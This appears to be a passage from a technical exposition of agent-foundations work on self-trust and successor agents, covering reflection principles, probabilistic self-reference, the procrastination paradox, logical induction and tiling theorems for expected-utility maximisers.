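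The self-correcting agent is the better model for a successor, because it has no false beliefs of this kind and can trust a useful part of its own reasoning. As in Fallenstein's sequence of theories, consistency is enough to trust sentences of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds of n". Since the agent can prove its own consistency, it can prove that all its settled beliefs of this form are true. For example, it can prove that it has a settled belief that 5 + 5 = 8 only if 5 + 5 does equal 8. The parent in the register example could not trust ordinary provability in this kind of case.

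The agent can't have the whole self-trust schema, because it satisfies necessitation and the four-line argument with γ would then make it inconsistent. Nor can it trust itself about every claim of the form "some number has this checkable property". Chao and Seraji, and Kikuchi and Kurahashi, prove that a Δ⁰₂ theory that extends PA and proves no false claims of this form cannot prove that it proves none. So the agent, like Fallenstein's theories, has no general principle that lets it trust a belief that the button will be pressed at some step. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) continues this work on how the complexity of a theory's definition affects whether the theory can prove its own soundness.

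### Acting before a belief has settled

A parent can read its successor's program and may be able to prove that the successor's settled beliefs are true. But the successor has to act on its current beliefs, which may not be settled. Suppose it is considering whether to run a program p that will erase the registers if it ever halts. The successor accepts "if p halts, I believe that it halts", which is true of its settled beliefs. It has found no proof that p halts, so it provisionally concludes that p never does, and runs it. An hour later p halts and erases the registers. The successor then withdraws its belief and settles on the truth, so the parent's proof was correct but did not prevent the erasure.

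Waiting longer does not solve the problem in general, because no program can calculate for every sentence how long to wait. If one could, it could run the successor for that long and read off the final answer, which would make the successor's beliefs decidable, and they are not. The successor also never finishes revising. If all its answers were final at some time t, its output at time t would decide every question. So at every moment, some of its current answers differ from its final ones, though perhaps none that affect the plan.

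The parent might instead ask for a proof that whatever the successor accepts *at any time* is true. But a program can list everything the successor ever accepts, so the parent can express "the successor accepts φ at some time" as an arithmetical formula, Acc(φ). The argument from δ ↔ ¬Acc(δ) then applies again, and a parent that runs the same program ends up with a false belief. The self-correcting agent can prove that its settled beliefs of the form "for every n …" are true, but it can't prove the same of everything it provisionally accepts, because δ has this form too.

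*Non-monotonicity and Real-time Reasoning* argues that the difficulty arises because all the proposed nonmonotonic logics involve a kind of self-reference, which leads to an inherent limit on resources. It recommends that designers pay closer attention to reasoning in real time.

How much this matters depends on whether the successor can undo its actions. Suppose the goal is for the registers to eventually hold a correct pair of numbers and keep it. The successor can write in the first pair on a list that it currently believes to be correct, and replace it whenever it changes its mind. Trust in the successor's settled beliefs is enough here, because if those beliefs about the pairs are true and some pair is correct, it will reach a correct one after finitely many corrections, although it may never know that it has. If the goal has a deadline or a mistake is permanent, the parent also needs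 to know how likely the successor is to withdraw a belief after acting on it. Yes-or-no beliefs don't include that likelihood. Methods such as logical induction, which assign probabilities to sentences and keep revising them, are an attempt to estimate it.

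## Do probabilistic reflection principles do better?

An agent with full introspection reaches a contradiction whether or not it believes the sentence γ, "I do not believe this sentence". An agent that assigns probabilities can instead give such a sentence a value between 0 and 1 and still know that value almost exactly.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this idea at a workshop, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result. In the draft, they object to the usual alternative of leaving paradoxical sentences undefined, because nothing limits how many sentences then stay undefined, and many ordinary properties also become undefined once self-reference is involved. This happened in the button chain, where the three-valued process left every claim about a later press undetermined.

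### The 2013 principle

P(φ) is the probability that the agent actually assigns to φ, and Pr(φ) is the term for this number in the sentences the agent thinks about. P is coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over possible worlds so that P(φ) is the weight of the worlds in which φ is true. The agent gives probability 1 to every theorem of its theory T, so it is as idealised as Moore's reasoner.

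The principle is that, for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. This gives the agent both positive and negative introspection, with a margin of error that can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

One might also want the converse, so that the agent is certain of a < Pr(φ) < b only when it is true. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the draft, shows why both directions can't hold together. Let G be a sentence equivalent to Pr(G) < 1. If both directions held, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the agent was certain that Pr(G) < 1. Because G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, the agent is certain of that exactly when P(G) = 1, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it equaled 1, which is a contradiction.

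With only one direction, such sentences have stable values. Let G be equivalent to Pr(G) < p, "my probability for this sentence is below p", where 0 < p ≤ 1.

- If P(G) were above p, the agent would be certain that it is above p. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were below p, the agent would be certain that it is below p. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.

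Both cases are impossible, so P(G) is exactly p. The agent knows that its probability for G is within any positive margin of p, but doesn't know whether it is below p. It gives probability p to P(G) being just below p, and 1−p to P(G) being at p or just above.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, the agent assigns probability 0 to the sentence 0 = 1, so it is certain that Pr(0=1) is below 0.9, and therefore certain of "if Pr(0=1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". A proof-based agent that accepted the corresponding statement would be inconsistent. In the probabilistic version, the sentence L from Löb's proof becomes "if Pr(L) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", which is G with p = 0.9. Its probability is exactly 0.9, but the agent isn't certain that it is at least 0.9. Löb's proof needs the step from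 having a belief to believing that one has it, and that step fails at the threshold.

### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof starts with an arbitrary coherent assignment P′. A correction of P′ is any coherent assignment that is certain of every true statement about P′ of the form a < Pr(φ) < b. An assignment obeys the 2013 principle if it is one of its own corrections.

Suppose G is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3". If P′ gives G probability 0.2, every correction gives it 1, and if P′ gives it 0.4, every correction gives it 0. But if P′ gives it exactly 0.3, the list only requires Pr(G) to be within every positive margin of 0.3. A correction may then give G any probability, including 0.3.

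Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to all sentences at once. It guarantees that some assignment is among its own corrections, provided that three conditions hold:

- The set of coherent assignments is non-empty, contains the average of any two of its members, and is compact, which roughly means that it has no gaps or missing edges.
- Every assignment has at least one correction, and the average of two corrections is also a correction.
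- If a series of assignments approaches a limit, and a series of their corrections does too, then the second limit is a correction of the first.

Yes-or-no belief fails the condition about averages because there is no state halfway between believing γ and not believing it. Each leads to the other, so the process can't stop at either. The two-way version of the principle also fails, because at exactly 0.3 it would force the correction to 0.

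The theorem provides no method for finding the assignment, and no program can compute one even roughly. The argument is much the same as for stable sets that contain arithmetic. If a program D estimated every probability to within 0.4, there would be an arithmetical sentence δ equivalent to "D's estimate for δ is below 0.5". PA proves δ if the estimate is below 0.5 and refutes it otherwise, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 either way.

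### How far the agent can trust itself

Suppose a parent and its successor share the assignment P, and the successor acts only on claims with probability 0.9 or more. The parent wants φ to be likely, given that Pr(φ) is at least 0.9. There are three cases:

| P(φ) | What the parent thinks about Pr(φ) | Probability of φ, given that Pr(φ) is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | certain that it is below 0.9 | the condition has probability 0 |
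| above 0.9 | certain that it is above 0.9 | P(φ), so above 0.9 |
| exactly 0.9 | certain only that it is very close to 0.9 | not guaranteed |

The first two rows repeat the two-case proof of self-trust for stable sets. The third row shows the drawback of allowing self-reference. For example, if φ is G and p = 0.9, the parent gives the condition probability 0.1, and G is certainly false if the condition holds.

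For most claims about registers, then, the parent trusts itself without any added premise. But it trusts only the probabilities it already has. As with stable sets, a successor with the same P cannot work out anything further, and the principle doesn't cover a successor that has made new observations.

A parent that approves a design would also like to believe something general about it. Let R be the claim "my probabilities are coherent, and they obey the reflection principle for every sentence". R is true of the agent, but the guide to the draft notes that a contradiction follows if the agent is certain of its own reflective consistency. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this by proving that the agent cannot give any positive probability to its own coherence together with a reflection principle of this kind. A short proof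 for R uses G with p = 1, "my probability for this sentence is below 1":

1. By the earlier argument, P(G) = 1.
2. Suppose that R and G are both true. Then Pr(G) is below 1. By R, the agent is certain of this, and so of the equivalent sentence G. But then Pr(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. So R implies that G is false.
3. Since G has probability 1, R has probability 0.

The agent is therefore certain that its probabilities are incoherent or violate the reflection principle somewhere, even though they are coherent and satisfy it. A parent with these probabilities can trust its successor on particular claims but cannot consistently believe that the successor meets its specification.

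The same sentence G restricts the worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, 0.99 and so on. In its view, the gap between Pr(G) and 1 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Such a gap exists only in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment that obeys the principle gives weight only to these models, and credits Fallenstein with the result. Yudkowsky reported the same defect in endless series of theories that each prove the next one sound, so moving from proof to probability doesn't remove it.

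### Beliefs that support themselves

The principle doesn't require the agent to have grounds for its probabilities. Let H be the sentence "I consider this sentence more likely than not", which is equivalent to Pr(H) > 0.5. If P(H) is 1, the agent is certain that Pr(H) is above 0.5, and therefore certain of H. If P(H) is 0, it is certain that Pr(H) is below 0.5, and therefore that H is false. Both kinds of assignment exist. Any correction of an assignment that gives H probability 1 also gives it probability 1, so Kakutani's theorem can be applied to those assignments alone, and the same is true for 0. An agent can thus be certain of H merely because it is certain of H, just as Moore's agent could believe p on the basis of Bp→p.

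Sentences like H are called truth-tellers. qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, approached them by trying to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. *How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Kripke's construction for truth. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities, possibly the whole range from 0 to 1. Like the three-valued process, this gives an agent little to act on when it knows only that a probability is between 0 and 1.

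### Putting off the goal with high confidence

Fallenstein found that agents built on the 2013 principle can fall into the procrastination paradox. As in the button chain, let q(n) be "the button is pressed at step n or later", and suppose that all the agents share P. Agent n now presses exactly when P(q(n+1)) is below 0.9. A simple argument shows what these agents do:

1. Since q(n+1) implies q(n), P(q(n+1)) is never higher than P(q(n)).
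2. Suppose that P(q(n)) is below 0.9 for some n. Then P(q(n+1)) is below 0.9 too, and the agents are certain that it is. They are therefore certain that agent n presses, so P(q(n)) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So P(q(n)) is at least 0.9 for every n, and nobody ever presses.

The yes-or-no version of this chain has no expansion unless we add trust as a premise. With probabilities, a suitable assignment always exists without this premise, but in every such assignment the agents wait forever and assign a probability of at least 0.9 to a false claim.

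*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in a simpler setting. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the random behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold it is asked about. In the example, the agent at each step must press a button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and may otherwise do as it likes. The only consistent answer is that the button gets pressed with probability 1 from every step onwards, so every agent may leave it unpressed.

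The post mentions Fallenstein's suggestion to restrict agents to goals in which sufficiently late actions matter very little. If each step of delay makes the press worth 10% less, waiting is worth at most 0.9 times as much as pressing now. The agent therefore presses now, however confident it is in its successors. Fallenstein and Soares also restricted their consistency-based agents to discounted rewards.

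One commenter on the post doubts that all reasonable goals have this form, and asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a fixed time and then dies could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Others are less troubled by the example, because many reasoning methods fail on infinite problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise. The reply is that a person sees at once that someone has to press, and a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete. The example also matters because the agents have no warning. Their probabilities satisfy the principle at every finite step.

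### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) replaced the ideal assignment with a sequence of assignments that a program can compute. On day n, the program gives probabilities Pₙ to finitely many sentences, while a separate proof search keeps adding theorems.

A common argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is sure to lose money. As Demski and colleagues explain, the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. This assumption is hard to apply to mathematics, where a bookmaker may have done a calculation that the bettor hasn't had time for. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent is not *easy* to exploit.

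In logical induction, probabilities are prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 0.7. A trader is any program that computes its buy and sell orders for day n in time polynomial in n, with orders that vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

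To set prices on day n, the program takes a finite number of traders, limits how much each can lose, and adds up their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the orders change continuously with the prices. The search always ends because each day it needs only an approximate fixed point for finitely many sentences, whereas the 2013 proof needed an exact one for infinitely many. The search is still far too slow for practical use.

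The self-referential sentences behave much as before. If each day has its own version of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below p", the prices of these sentences approach p as the days pass. If the prices stayed clearly below p, the sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying them cheaply. If the prices stayed clearly above p, the sentences would be false, and a trader could keep selling them at a profit.

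### Trust in one's own later judgement

Logical inductors have a form of self-trust that goes beyond beliefs they already hold. Let f(n) be a day later than n, let φₙ be a claim that the inductor considers on day n, and let pₙ be a threshold. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n. In the formula, φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

Eₙ[φₙ × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

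Roughly, if the inductor learned today that it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it would already give φₙ a probability of about pₙ or more. The theorem has these conditions:

- A program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so the later day isn't itself too hard to identify.
- A program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n.
- The threshold pₙ is a rational number that depends on prices up to day n only through the continuous rules that traders can use.
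- Ind is a ramp instead of a sharp test. It is 0 while the later price is at or below pₙ, rises steadily, and reaches 1 when the price exceeds pₙ by a small amount δₙ. A program can calculate δₙ in time polynomial in n.
- The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

The ramp handles the case that broke self-trust under the 2013 principle. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below p". If the later price is even slightly above p, φₙ is false, so trust would fail under a sharp test. The ramp gives a tiny excess over p almost no weight, and the inductor comes to expect no larger excess.

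Suppose a parent faces a long series of register problems. For each one, its successor is the same program run until day f(n). Let φₙ be "the pair of numbers that the successor writes for problem n meets the goal". The parent needn't know which pair that will be or repeat the successor's search. If it will give φₙ a probability above 0.95 by day f(n), then in the long run it treats this as grounds for a probability of about 0.95 now. This is progress on the Vingean principle, because Moore's parent could only trust a successor about actions it had already judged.

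The successor has to assign a probability to φₙ, the claim about its own choice. Assigning a high probability to the pair it selects isn't enough, because a search for the pair with the highest assigned probability tends to select pairs whose probabilities are overestimated.

This trust has a better basis than a rule requiring the agent to agree with its later self. If current prices kept differing from what the later prices would justify, a trader could profit from the gap. Traders can also profit from lasting errors about claims that the proof search eventually settles, so the later judgement tends to be better.

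### What an agent choosing now is missing

The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit and guarantees nothing about any particular day. If we replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. Demski and colleagues also note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

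Waiting for the prices to become reliable doesn't work in general because, as with beliefs that settle only in the limit, no program can calculate for every sentence how long to wait. The theorem also doesn't cover a single decision, because it concerns infinite sequences of sentences and days. A parent that must choose once whether to let its successor copy numbers from an old file has only one sentence and one day. It could cite a good record on similar problems, but that would be ordinary evidence about its successor, with no guarantee from the theorem.

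The theorem also applies only to the same inductor on a later day. A parent that wants to build a successor that runs a faster program or has a different source of observations needs a further reason to trust the successor's prices as much as its own future prices.

Logical inductors can also procrastinate. Let agent n act on day n and press the button exactly when Pₙ(q(n+1)) is below 0.9.

1. Suppose that infinitely many agents press. Then every q(n+1) is true, and provable too, because one can calculate the prices day by day until the next press.
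2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly write down a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. From some day on, then, Pₙ(q(n+1)) stays above 0.9 and nobody presses, which contradicts step 1.
3. So only finitely many agents press. After the last of them, every agent gives a probability of at least 0.9 to a later press that never comes.

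No trader can profit from this error, because no finite computation shows that the button will stay unpressed forever. The inductor may press a few times early on, while its prices are still poor, but it stops permanently as its reasoning improves.

### Trust between expected-utility maximisers

Whether an agent will leave its successor alone depends on how it chooses actions as well as on what it believes. Demski and colleagues define one decision-maker as trusting another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, and the earlier results either used one calculation to determine every action or assumed that the agent's decisions fit together.

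Their third theorem comes closer to real trust. The agent chooses one response at a time, picking the action with the highest expected utility. Treat one decision as the parent's and another as the successor's. The parent could intervene to make the successor write 2 and 6, or it could leave the successor to make its own choice. The proof compares these options as follows:

| Step | Comparison | Reason |
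|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervening is worth as much as an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the successor writes 2 and 6 anyway | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 2 | That is worth no more than the best combination of a parent's action and a successor's action | definition of "best" |
| 3 | The best combination is worth no more than the parent's best action, given that the successor does its part of the best combination, whatever that is | Faith in Joint Argmax |
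| 4 | The successor's part of the best combination is the action that looks best in the successor's own calculation | Action Coordination |
| 5 | The parent is already certain that the successor will do what looks best in that calculation, so this condition changes nothing | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The parent therefore never strictly prefers to intervene. In the table, the parent considers only its own actions that modify nothing. A further assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that an intervention changes only one response and cannot force another intervention.

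Unlike Moore's parent, this one doesn't have to know what its successor will do, only the rule by which it chooses. But step 3 places a strong condition on the parent's expectations. Suppose the parent has calculated that writing 2 and 6 has an expected utility of 0.9. It knows that its successor will take the best action, but it hasn't worked out which action that is, and it values "whatever turns out best" at 0.6. It would then prefer to force the successor to write 2 and 6. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the parent to value the unknown action at 0.9 or more.

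Demski and colleagues compare meeting this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think the requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. An ideal reasoner could meet it by doing all the calculations, but a parent that builds a successor to avoid doing them may not be able to.

The requirement is also one-sided, since a parent that *over*estimates its successor's choice satisfies it too, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. The probabilities in the theorem are the parent's own beliefs, which needn't be accurate, so the theorem shows only that the parent will leave its successor alone, not that the successor will do well. Agents in the button chain would also see no reason to interfere with their successors.

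The proof places one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 framework to do this without contradiction, but note that it isn't computationally feasible. They prefer to start from logical induction, which raises two further problems.

The first concerns an updateless agent's starting beliefs, which guide all its later choices. A logical inductor's starting beliefs are close to arbitrary, so the agent should use its later calculations without giving up useful commitments. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. You first see some practice flips. If the coin then lands heads, a perfect predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100, provided you would have paid on heads.

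- If the predictor considers what you would do after the flips you actually saw, you should use them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- If the predictor averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay.

Evidence should influence the choice exactly when it also influences the predictor. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for the results of calculations, but they don't yet know how to define an "observation" for an agent that learns by thinking.

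The second problem arises if an agent's observation is its complete list of current beliefs. A sentence that describes all of a logical inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, adds rules for these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further conditions will lead to a more realistic theorem.

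*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated note, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the parent undervalue its successor's choice by some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only in Step 3, and the later steps don't magnify the error, so an intervention can look at most ε better than leaving the successor alone. The note then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kinds of decision and compares its estimates with the rewards it gets. It argues that under suitable conditions the agent's average error over all rounds so far approaches zero. The other steps also hold only approximately for such an agent, and the note bounds their errors in a similar way.

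Even if the proofs are correct, an average error that approaches zero is weak protection against a permanent change. Suppose the parent badly undervalues its successor at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but is accurate at all others. Its average error approaches zero, but there are always later rounds at which it would rewrite the successor. The main result also needs assumptions about how the two decisions are related, for example that the parent's action gives no information about what the successor will do. The note proposes replacing these assumptions with other conditions or with a requirement to explore. Exploration is a reasonable way to learn about register problems, but a poor one when a single bad successor could do lasting damage.

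### The four kinds of belief side by side

In the table, a fixed point is a state of belief that matches the agent's beliefs about that state. "Three-valued belief" is the process that evaluates each part of a premise separately.

| | Autoepistemic belief | Three-valued belief | 2013 principle | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed point? | Sometimes none, sometimes several; no consistent one once the language contains γ | Always, but it may leave questions undetermined | Always, if T is consistent | An approximate one each day |
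| Must beliefs be grounded? | No, unless one adopts a stricter kind of expansion | Yes | No | No |
| Can a program compute it? | Yes for finitely many premises without arithmetic; with arithmetic, at best by guessing and revising | Yes for finitely many premises without arithmetic; not in general with it | No, not even roughly | Yes, but very slowly |
| Can trust support itself? | Yes, if self-trust is a premise | No | Yes, and the button is never pressed | Yes, and pressing eventually stops for good |
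| Which successors can the parent trust? | One with the same beliefs, about actions already judged | One that it could have approved without self-trust | One with the same probabilities, claim by claim | Itself after further thought, in the long run |
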